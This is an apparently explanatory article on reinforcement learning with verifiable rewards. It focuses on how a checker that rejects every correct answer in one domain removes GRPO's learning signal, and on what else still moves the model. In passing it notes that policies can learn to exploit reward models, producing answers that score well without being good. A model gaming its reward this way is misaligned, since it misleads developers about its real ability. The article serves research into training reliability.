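# Verifier and reward-model false negatives that cover a whole domain, and their effect on reinforcement learning

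## How rewards from a checker train a language model

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During post-training, developers train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

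In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe. *Tulu 3* kept the existing procedure for training on human preferences but replaced the learned scoring network with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that such training raised one model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

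### One training step

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies how faulty checkers affect training, using arithmetic questions like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and each answer sampled from it during training is a *rollout*. Sampling is partly random, so four rollouts for the same question will usually differ. A short program extracts the boxed answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored answer. If one rollout has the correct answer, 79.637, and the other three have wrong answers, the correct one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

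The four rollouts form a *group*, and the next job is to turn their rewards into a direction for the update. RLVR often does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO gives each rollout an *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

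Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some software divides by $G - 1$ rather than $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. Nothing important hangs on this.)

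The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and each one depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the others. If three of the four rollouts had been correct, each of them would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A correct rollout therefore pushes the policy harder when few others in its group are correct. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

The update itself is simple to state. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write its core as

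$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, $x$ for the question and $y_i$ for a rollout. The gradient term is the change in the parameters that would make rollout $y_i$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy along that direction, and a negative advantage moves it the opposite way.

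GRPO in its basic form applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, as *DeepSeekMath* specifies. So although the program in the example checked only the number in the box, the update also raises the probability of everything before it, including the reasoning, the layout, and the language the policy wrote in.

This procedure never shows the policy a correct solution. It can only make outputs more likely if the policy already writes them some of the time. In Rad and colleagues' formal model of the process, a policy that starts with zero probability of answering a question correctly stays at zero.

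Real training steps do the same thing on a larger scale. Egashira and colleagues used 64 questions per step with 4 rollouts each. *DeepSeek-R1* describes steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and a first run of 10,400 such steps. The algorithm computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each question's group of rollouts, so it never compares answers to different questions. But all the groups contribute to a single update of the same parameters.

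Clipping and the *KL penalty* limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The KL penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. It is named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, regardless of whether any answer was right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives a recent statement of GRPO with both clipping and the penalty, using the frozen starting model as the reference. *DeepSeekMath* weighted the penalty at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

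*Tulu 3* used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward and compares each rollout's reward with that estimate, rather than with a group average as GRPO does.

### Where the reward comes from

The program that compared boxed numbers is a *verifier*, a program or model that takes a question and a rollout and returns a reward, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare an answer with.

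Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference. They may compare the text directly, or use numerical tolerances or algebra software so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as equal. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* extracted the final number in the response and compared it with the answer key.

Execution-based checkers run the answer. For programming problems, the checker compiles the policy's code and runs it on unit tests, which are prepared inputs with known correct outputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this set-up for problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Proof checkers are also in this category. For example, if the policy writes a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, the Lean software can check mechanically that each step follows.

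Model judges are language models that check whether a rollout agrees with a reference. Developers use them when a correct answer can be worded in more ways than a fixed rule could match.

Some requests, such as one for a poem, have no reference answer. For these, developers use a *reward model*, a network trained to give a rollout a continuous score. It usually learns from comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to score the preferred answer higher. Another language model can make the comparisons instead of people, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, which used 66,000 such pairs for its helpfulness reward model. The advantage formula works on continuous scores as well as on zeros and ones, and *DeepSeekMath* first presented GRPO with a reward model.

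A known weakness of reward models is that a policy can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek-AI gave this as a reason for not using them on its reasoning tasks, and in the final stage of training it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Rule-based verifiers are harder to exploit in this way. According to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, they seldom accept a wrong answer but are brittle, and may reject a correct one because it comes in an unexpected form.

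One training run often draws on several of these sources. The last stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used rules to reward answers in mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. *Tulu 3* combined about 30,000 prompts from two mathematics collections and one collection of instructions with checkable constraints, and used a different method to extract and check answers for each collection. A fault in one checker can therefore affect a single *domain*, meaning a set of questions of one kind, such as chemistry questions or questions in one language, while the rest of the run receives sound rewards.

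### Correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Egashira and colleagues distinguish the verifier $V$ that a training run uses from the *ground-truth verifier* $V^*$, also called the oracle, which is always right. The oracle is mostly hypothetical, sometimes because it would cost too much. The 10,400-step run in *DeepSeek-R1* needed about 5.3 million verdicts, and paying a strong language model, let alone a human expert, for each one would cost far more than running a short script. In other cases, nobody knows how to build an oracle. Unit tests, for example, cover a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on another input. What counts as right also depends on the designer's goals. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps should not pass.

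A cheaper verifier that stands in for the oracle can go wrong in two directions. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Cai and colleagues give the example of a policy that answers 12/36 where the key has 1/3. A *false positive* is an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts, such as a faulty program that happens to pass every test. Each error has a rate:

$$\text{FNR} = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{correct}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{incorrect})$$

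The false-negative rate is the share of *correct* answers that the verifier rejects. It is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are mistaken, which can be very different. For example, a policy might give 100 correct and 900 incorrect answers. If the verifier rejects 50 of the correct ones and all of the incorrect ones, the false-negative rate is 50%, but only 50 of the 950 rejections (about 5%) are mistakes.

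A single number, *Youden's J*, combines the two rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for an incorrect one. If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, correct answers receive 0.8 on average, incorrect ones receive 0.1, and J is 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At a J of 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and below 0 it accepts incorrect answers more often. Rad and colleagues show that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or degrades it.

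However, verifiers with the same J can give a training algorithm very different rewards. A verifier that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and so does one that rejects every answer. The error rates used to calculate J are also averages over the questions tested, so a verifier can have a low false-negative rate overall and a rate of 100% in one small domain.

### The score that training reports

Without the oracle, there is no way to measure directly how well training is going. Egashira and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The *verifier reward*, which training optimizes, is the average reward that the verifier in use gives to the policy's rollouts. The *oracle reward*, which measures true performance, is the average that the ground-truth verifier would give to the same rollouts. If three rollouts in a group of four are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, the verifier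 reward is 0.5 and the oracle reward is 0.75.

The difference between them can be large even without training. When the *Tulu 3* project graded competition mathematics, switching to a more flexible method of extracting the final answer sometimes raised the same model's reported score by up to 10 points.

To follow both quantities at once, Egashira and colleagues chose a task simple enough for an exact checker, the decimal sums described above, and deliberately added errors to that checker. They tuned the difficulty so that their models began at an oracle reward of roughly 0.2 and reached 0.9 with clean rewards, which left plenty of room to measure the effect of each error. In an ordinary training run, only the verifier reward is available. When it is low, the model may be weak or the checker may be wrong, and the reward curve doesn't show which.

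In the extreme case, the verifier gives a domain zero reward throughout training. Suppose a run includes chemistry questions and the checker rejects every answer to them, right or wrong. The rewards would be identical whether the policy solved one in ten of these questions or nine in ten. Egashira and colleagues discuss this case in one sentence and ran no experiment on it. They argue that training on such a domain can do no more than plateau, meaning that performance there stops short of what correct rewards would have achieved. It remains unclear what happens to the model's true performance in that domain, since rewards from the other domains in the run keep changing the same parameters.

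## What counts as a domain-wide false negative

The chemistry checker in the last example gives every answer a reward of 0, whatever the answer contains. In general, a *domain-wide false negative* is an error on a set of questions $D$ such that

$$V(x, y) = 0 \quad \text{for every question } x \in D \text{ and every answer } y,$$

although the questions in $D$ have correct answers. The last condition is there because a checker can have good reason to reject everything. If a question asks for the largest prime number, no number is correct, and a checker that rejects them all has made no mistake.

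In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write $A_x$ for the answers to question $x$ that the verifier accepts and $G_x$ for the correct answers. With a perfect verifier, the two sets are identical. In this notation, a domain-wide false negative means that for every question $x$ in $D$, $A_x$ is empty but $G_x$ is not. Moya and colleagues study only false positives and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, which rules out the case defined here.

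Whether the verifier rejects a correct answer depends only on the question. If the question is in $D$, the reward is 0 whatever notation, language or method of solution the policy uses. The verifier rejects every answer to these questions, which is an error only when the answer is correct.

### Random and systematic errors

Researchers often classify verifier errors as random or systematic, but a domain-wide false negative doesn't fit neatly into either category. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it is "a function of both the query and model output". Gupta and Joshi adopt this distinction but define a systematic error as one that depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

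Gupta and Joshi's restatement leaves out the question, so a checker that rejects every chemistry answer fits neither of their categories. Its errors depend on the question, so they aren't random, but they don't depend on any property of the response, so they aren't systematic either. Egashira and colleagues' wording covers the case if "a function of both" includes functions that ignore one input, as it normally does in mathematics.

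The survey's definition leaves this out, but Gupta and Joshi later discuss systematic errors tied to particular inputs and mention the plateau that Egashira and colleagues expect in a wholly rejected domain. Egashira and colleagues aren't entirely consistent either. Their conclusion describes systematic errors more narrowly, as wrong rewards for outputs with a certain property. Both kinds of false negative in their training runs, one based on format and the other on language, fit that description.

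Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives delay training much as random ones do, and they attribute this to the policy learning to avoid the outputs that the verifier wrongly rejects. A reader who takes "systematic" to mean "not random" could mistakenly extend that finding to a domain the verifier rejects entirely, where the policy has no accepted outputs to switch to.

### Related kinds of false negative

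In *random rejection*, correct answers fail by chance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) produced it in *Noise-corrected GRPO* by flipping the verdict on each response separately, with one fixed probability for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. If a verifier randomly rejects 20% of correct answers, a correct answer to any question still has an 80% chance of a reward, and the same answer may pass once and fail the next time.

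A checker with a random rejection rate of 100% that accepted no wrong answers would reject every answer. The highest false-negative rate in the results that Rad and colleagues tabulate is 70%, well short of this. They also trained at a J of 0, the value that a rejected domain has, but with both error rates at 50%. That checker still rewarded half of all answers, so the run doesn't test the domain-wide case.

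In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the verdicts on randomly chosen groups of rollouts. This is closer to a domain-wide false negative than noise applied to each answer separately, because it affects all the answers in a group together. But the groups are chosen at random rather than by the kind of question, and flipping the verdicts also rewards wrong answers, which rejecting every answer would not do.

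Real verifiers' errors seem to fall between independent errors and errors that affect a whole group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, analysed 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.530. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors were no more alike within a group than across groups, and 1 would mean that each group contained either eight errors or none. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about 0 for answers with units to 0.685 for answers with square roots. Xin cautions that question difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If verifiers err more often on some questions than on others, errors will cluster by group even when they are independent within each question.

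A *pattern-specific* false negative depends on some feature of the answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserved their meaning. In some cases, a checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop added. Such a checker accepts fewer correct answers than it should, but it still accepts some, so a policy that leaves out the full stop gets its reward.

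A pattern can also cover most of a domain. Suppose a chemistry checker accepts only answers that match the key character for character, and 5% of the policy's correct answers do. The false-negative rate in chemistry is then 95%, and J is 0.05. This is much closer to total rejection than to a working checker, but the policy still receives some rewards, all for correct answers. The strict definition excludes this case, as it excludes any question for which the verifier accepts even one answer.

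A wrong answer key is a different case because it gives the policy a signal that rewards a mistake. If whoever prepared the key for the earlier sum, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, subtracted both of the later numbers by mistake, the key reads −1401.875. The verifier then accepts −1401.875 and rejects the correct answer, 79.637, every time. If the policy gives 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and 6 of the wrong ones are also −1401.875, the false-negative rate is 100%, the false-positive rate is 20%, and J is −0.2.

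The table summarises these differences. It assumes that the verifier accepts no wrong answers except where a wrong key makes it do so.

| Kind of error | What determines whether a correct answer fails | What the verifier accepts | J on the affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | Chance | Any correct answer, some of the time | 1 − FNR |
| Pattern-specific rejection | A feature of the answer | Correct answers that avoid the pattern | 1 − FNR, and changes with the policy's habits |
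| Near-total rejection of a domain | The question and the answer | A few correct answers | Slightly above 0 |
| Wrong answer key | The question | One wrong answer | 0 or below |
| Domain-wide false negative | The question | Nothing | 0 |

### Borderline cases and a practical definition

The most extreme checker that Egashira and colleagues trained with gave a reward of 0 to every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Their policies wrote almost entirely in English at first, so the false-negative rate began close to 100%. This isn't a rejected domain, because a correct answer in Chinese gets a reward of 1 and the policies did find ways past the check, but it would have looked much like one at the first training step.

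A checker that accepts only an unexpected format is harder to classify. In Xin's audit, the share of boxed answers that a checker accepted ranged from 0.0% to 75.1%. Xin doesn't count rejecting boxed answers as a defect, since some of these checkers are only meant to compare bare answers and have no step for removing a box. But a developer might pair a checker that accepts no boxed answers with a prompt that tells the policy to box its answer, and forget to extract the contents of the box. The checker would then reject every correct answer from a policy that follows the prompt, even though it would accept a bare 79.637.

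A checker can also fail by returning no verdict. One of the four checkers in the same audit did this on all 634 test answers in set notation because it could not parse them. Xin counts such failures separately from rejections, but they have the same effect on training if the software turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0. Even then, some correct answers in set notation would probably be accepted, because this checker first compares the answer's text directly with the key and should pass an identical one.

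These cases call for a second, practical version of the definition. Since training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, the relevant quantity is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer which the current policy $\pi$ samples:

$$p_x = P_{y \sim \pi}\big(V(x, y) = 1\big)$$

A verifier rejects a domain *in practice* if $p_x$ is so small for every question in it that the training run is unlikely to sample any accepted answer, even though the policy samples correct ones.

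How small $p_x$ must be depends on the length of the run. If $p_x$ has the same value $p$ for every question throughout the run, the chance of at least one accepted answer in $N$ rollouts is $1 - (1 - p)^N$. The 500-step runs of Egashira and colleagues each sampled 128,000 rollouts. If a tenth of those, 12,800, go to one domain and $p$ is one in a thousand, the expected number of rewards is about 13, which gives the policy some signal to learn from. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of even one reward is about 1.3%.

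The definition requires that the policy sample correct answers, to distinguish a faulty verifier from questions that are too hard. If the policy never solves a question, even a perfect verifier would score every answer zero.

Under the practical definition, whether a wrong answer key counts depends on how likely the policy is to produce it. The policy can reach −1401.875 by an ordinary mistake, but it would be very unlikely to write a key that contains a typing error, such as 79.673 for 79.637. The same is true if an answer file has slipped by one row, so that every question in a domain has its neighbour's answer. The strict definition excludes both cases because the verifier accepts something, but in practice the policy would get almost no reward. Experiments can use wrong keys that are much easier to match. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which the keys were the model's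 own wrong answers.

Strict rejection depends only on the checker, so nothing the policy learns can change it. Rejection in practice also depends on the policy, so it can end during training. For example, a policy might learn the required format from another domain in the same run and start earning rewards in a domain where it previously earned none.

### Why an average hides a rejected domain

Suppose that a policy gives 1,000 correct answers, 100 of them in chemistry. The checker rejects everything in chemistry and is perfect elsewhere.

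| | Correct answers | Wrongly rejected | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Everything else | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Overall | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0% | 0.9 |

A checker that randomly rejects one in ten correct answers in every domain would have the same overall figures. A J of 0.9 describes that checker accurately, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slightly slower training than with perfect rewards. But they define J for a single question. In the chemistry example, J is 0 for a chemistry question, and no question in the run has the overall value of 0.9.

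The overall false-negative rate is an average of the rates in each domain, weighted by the domain's share of correct answers, not of questions. A domain where the policy is weak therefore gets less weight than its share of the questions. Suppose a checker rejects every correct chemistry answer and accepts every correct answer elsewhere. Chemistry makes up 20% of the questions, and the policy solves 20% of those and 45% of the rest. Out of every 100 answers, 4 are correct chemistry answers and 36 are correct answers elsewhere, so the overall false-negative rate is 4/40, or 10%. If training then raises accuracy elsewhere to 90% and leaves chemistry where it was, the rate falls to 4/76, or about 5%, even though the checker has not changed.

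Published figures are often averages of this kind. One evaluation program reportedly accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and, as Xin points out, we can't tell from that figure where the other 6% are. They could be scattered across the test set or make up one entire category. Rare categories are especially easy to miss. Set and interval notation accounted for only 0.1% of the answers in the collections Xin drew on, so Xin had to generate more to test them. If a checker failed on every such answer, its overall score would drop by only about 0.1 percentage points.

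Rejection also varies with question difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Even the higher rate is not close to total rejection. But hard questions produce fewer correct answers, so a pooled rate would be closer to the rate for easy questions.

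## Why the learning signal disappears, and what can still change the model

If a checker rejects every chemistry answer, GRPO cannot learn from the chemistry questions which answers are better. The argument has four steps:

1. Every chemistry answer receives a reward of 0.
2. All the answers in a group respond to the same question, so a chemistry group contains only zeros. Its mean and its standard deviation are both 0.
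3. Every advantage in the group is therefore 0. (Taken literally, the formula gives 0/0. In practice, software adds a small constant to the standard deviation, as Yu, Li and colleagues do in *EP-GRPO* (2026), and 0 divided by a small constant is 0.)
4. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the chemistry groups add nothing to it.

Giving rejected answers a negative reward instead of 0 makes no difference when every answer in the group is rejected. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each failure as −λ, where λ is positive, before they normalize the group. If all four answers score −λ, their mean is also −λ, and every advantage is still 0.

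This argument covers basic GRPO, where the checker's verdict is the whole reward and nothing else enters the update. Many training runs add to this, and some additions would change how the policy answers chemistry questions. No published experiment seems to have tested them with a checker that rejects a whole domain, so we have to infer their effects in that case from the algorithms.

### How the update depends on the spread of rewards

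Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $k$ be the number of accepted answers in a group of $G$. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Write $s_i$ for the gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ in the update. Each accepted answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each rejected answer has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Putting these into the update gives

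$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $s_i$ over the accepted answers and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the rejected ones. The difference between the averages gives the update its direction, and σ scales it. In a group of four, σ is 0.5 if the checker accepts two answers, 0.433 if it accepts one, and 0 if it accepts none. Bay and Yearick call the two sets of answers correct and incorrect, but the algorithm has only the checker's verdicts to go on. If the chemistry checker rejects four correct answers, $k$ is 0 and so is the update.

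Some related algorithms have the same problem. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has σ² in place of σ. The leave-one-out method (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group. Bay and Yearick show that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, so they are also 0 when all the rewards in a group are equal. RLOO's baseline therefore can't mask the loss of signal in such a group, although Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, write that the baselines in PPO and RLOO partly mask it.

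Even when the checker works, it often gives every answer in a group the same verdict. If the policy has a probability $p$ of producing an accepted answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same verdict is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Yu and colleagues logged a GRPO run on a mathematics dataset, also with groups of eight, and found zero-variance groups in 58.77% of its 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. A group in which every answer scores zero is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with the checker.

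Sampling more answers helps when a question is hard, but not when the checker rejects the whole domain. If the policy solves a hard question 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has about a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, while a group of 64 has a chance of under 4%. If the checker rejects everything, all the rewards are zero at any group size.

Bay and Yearick's result is about the answers in one sampled group. An older theorem concerns the expected gradient, which is the average over all the answers the policy might give, and it also covers continuous rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, write $V(x;\theta)$ for the policy's expected reward on a question $x$ and prove that

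$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\text{STD}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}.$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to a change in its parameters. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's possible answers. When STD is small, the gradient must also be small, even if the expected reward is far from its maximum.

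In a strictly rejected domain, the expected reward is 0 for every policy, so its gradient is exactly 0 and the theorem isn't needed. The theorem is more useful for a domain that the checker rejects in practice, where a few acceptable answers exist but the policy almost never writes them. If one answer in a million would pass, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.001, and raising that to the power 2/3 gives 0.01. For a question that the policy gets right half the time, the same term is 0.63. The theorem only limits how large the gradient can be. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing, and this factor is 250,000 times smaller at one in a million than at one half.

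Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO. Their bound has a second term, which is 0 at the start of each round of updates and grows as the policy moves away from the version that sampled the rollouts. In their analysis, PPO's advantage is the reward minus the true expected reward. In a rejected domain, both are 0, so the update is zero throughout the round.

They also tested for the effect in practice on GRUE, a benchmark for training language models by reinforcement learning. Three of its seven datasets, including NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and ToTTo (descriptions of tables), contained many inputs on which the pretrained model's outputs earned nearly the same low reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these inputs. On datasets where such inputs were more common, it also did worse relative to training on example answers. Higher learning rates, a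 temperature setting and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem.

These experiments date from 2023 and used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards. The cause also differed from a verifier's false negatives, because the models gave almost all their probability to answers of similar, poor quality, and the reward function could have scored a better answer higher if they had produced one. Still, the experiments tested one possible objection to the zero-gradient argument, which is that the optimizer might amplify a weak signal. Razin and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch and so doesn't make one input's contribution any larger compared with the others.

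### Baselines from outside the group

GRPO takes its baseline from the group. Suppose the software instead subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, and the batch has one mathematics question with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and one chemistry question with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, so every chemistry answer gets an advantage of −0.25. The chemistry question now contributes to the update, and this seems to teach the policy that its chemistry answers are bad.

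On average, however, this has no effect. Write $b$ for the baseline. The expected contribution of a chemistry answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(0-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so they cannot all fall together. Training samples likely answers more often and so penalizes them more often, and in expectation the effects of these penalties cancel exactly. The derivation requires a baseline that does not depend on the answer. A batch average normally depends on it slightly because it includes the answer's own reward, but here that reward is 0 whatever the answer contains.

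In a single step, the updates from individual answers rarely cancel. Suppose a simplified policy with one parameter answers a chemistry question correctly 30% of the time, so a group of four answers contains 1.2 correct ones on average. If each answer gets an advantage of −0.25, a group with two correct answers lowers the parameter by 0.05 times the step size, which makes correct answers less likely. A group with one correct answer raises it by 0.0125 times the step size, and a group with none raises it by 0.075 times the step size. Over many steps, this noise makes the policy drift at random. The noise also grows as the policy improves at mathematics. If all four mathematics answers in the batch are correct, the batch average is 0.5 and each chemistry answer gets an advantage of −0.5 instead of −0.25.

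The cancellation is exact for the first update on a fresh set of rollouts. If the software reuses them for more updates, or if clipping cuts off some of the changes, a small systematic effect may remain.

PPO's baseline comes from a separate network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the reward. Suppose the critic initially predicts 0.3 for chemistry questions. Since every answer gets a reward of 0, each has an advantage of about −0.3. A prediction that depends only on the question acts like the batch average and adds only noise. But critics for language models usually make a new prediction after each token, and PPO implementations often base part of a token's advantage on how the prediction changes. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the policy writes "let me check this", those words may get a positive advantage even though the final reward will be 0.

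A critic that has learned mostly from mathematics could therefore train the policy to write chemistry answers that look like successful mathematics answers. This effect would be systematic, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the chemistry. It should fade as the critic learns from the chemistry rewards to predict 0 throughout. Razin and colleagues' result for PPO doesn't cover the period before that, because it assumes the baseline is already the true expected reward.

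### Rewards for length and format

Developers often add small rewards or penalties for things other than correctness. Suppose a run subtracts up to 0.02 for long answers. In a rejected domain, the correctness reward is always 0, so the total rewards for a group of four answers might be 0, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. Their mean is −0.01 and their standard deviation is about 0.007. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by this small standard deviation, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and the longest gets −1.41.

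The table compares this group with one in which the checker accepts the shortest answer.

| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects every answer | 0, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Checker accepts the shortest answer | 1, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | +1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.59 |

When the checker accepts correct answers, the length penalty makes a difference of only 0.02 between the rejected answers. When it rejects everything, the same penalty determines the whole update, and the advantages are about as large as those for a correct answer in a working domain. The policy would learn to give shorter chemistry answers. If it needs long reasoning to answer correctly, its true accuracy could fall, and no reward for correct answers would counteract this. The effect would be much weaker under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages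 are +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01.

A reward for format can act the same way. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained models on several kinds of puzzle with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. If their checker marked every answer wrong, a group of four answers with three in the right format would get rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The advantages would be +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the other, the same as if the checker had marked those three correct. Once the policy formats every answer properly, the rewards are equal again and the signal disappears. A length penalty could provide a signal for longer, because answers can keep getting shorter.

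### Changes that don't depend on the reward

The KL penalty still applies in a rejected domain, because it doesn't depend on rewards. Yu and colleagues note that when all the advantages in a step are zero, only this penalty contributes to the update. The policy usually starts as the reference model, so the penalty has no effect at first. If training on mathematics later changes the policy's chemistry answers, the penalty on the chemistry questions pushes those answers back toward the reference model's, whether the change was good or bad.

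The strength of this pull varies between runs. *DeepSeek-R1* regularly updated its reference model, so its penalty pulled the policy only toward a recent version of itself. Ramesh and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0, as did Aphale and Liu in their main experiments, so in those runs the penalty could not prevent unwanted changes in a domain or limit improvements.

Some runs include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The reward for correct answers normally counteracts this bonus. If the verifier rejects every chemistry answer, only the KL penalty, if the run has one, counteracts it, so the policy's chemistry answers would become more random.

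The optimizer can also move the parameters when the gradient is zero. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so it keeps moving the parameters in an earlier direction for some time. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Aphale and Liu suggest that both can damage a model that has lost its reward signal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on example solutions for different lengths of time and then applied GRPO with groups of eight. In one run with the longest-trained version, the share of attempts that solved the problem fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. They calculate that when the success rate is below about 8.3%, more than half of the groups of eight contain no success. Adding a KL penalty didn't rescue this version of the model.

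This is only weak evidence about momentum and weight decay. At a success rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one success and produce an update, and those updates might have caused some of the damage. Aphale and Liu's additional experiments varied the KL penalty and the training on example solutions, but not the optimizer.

The other domains in the run are likely to matter more. All domains share the same parameters, so an update $\Delta\theta$ that comes entirely from mathematics also changes the probability of a chemistry answer $y'$ to a chemistry question $x'$. For a small update, the change is approximately

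$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

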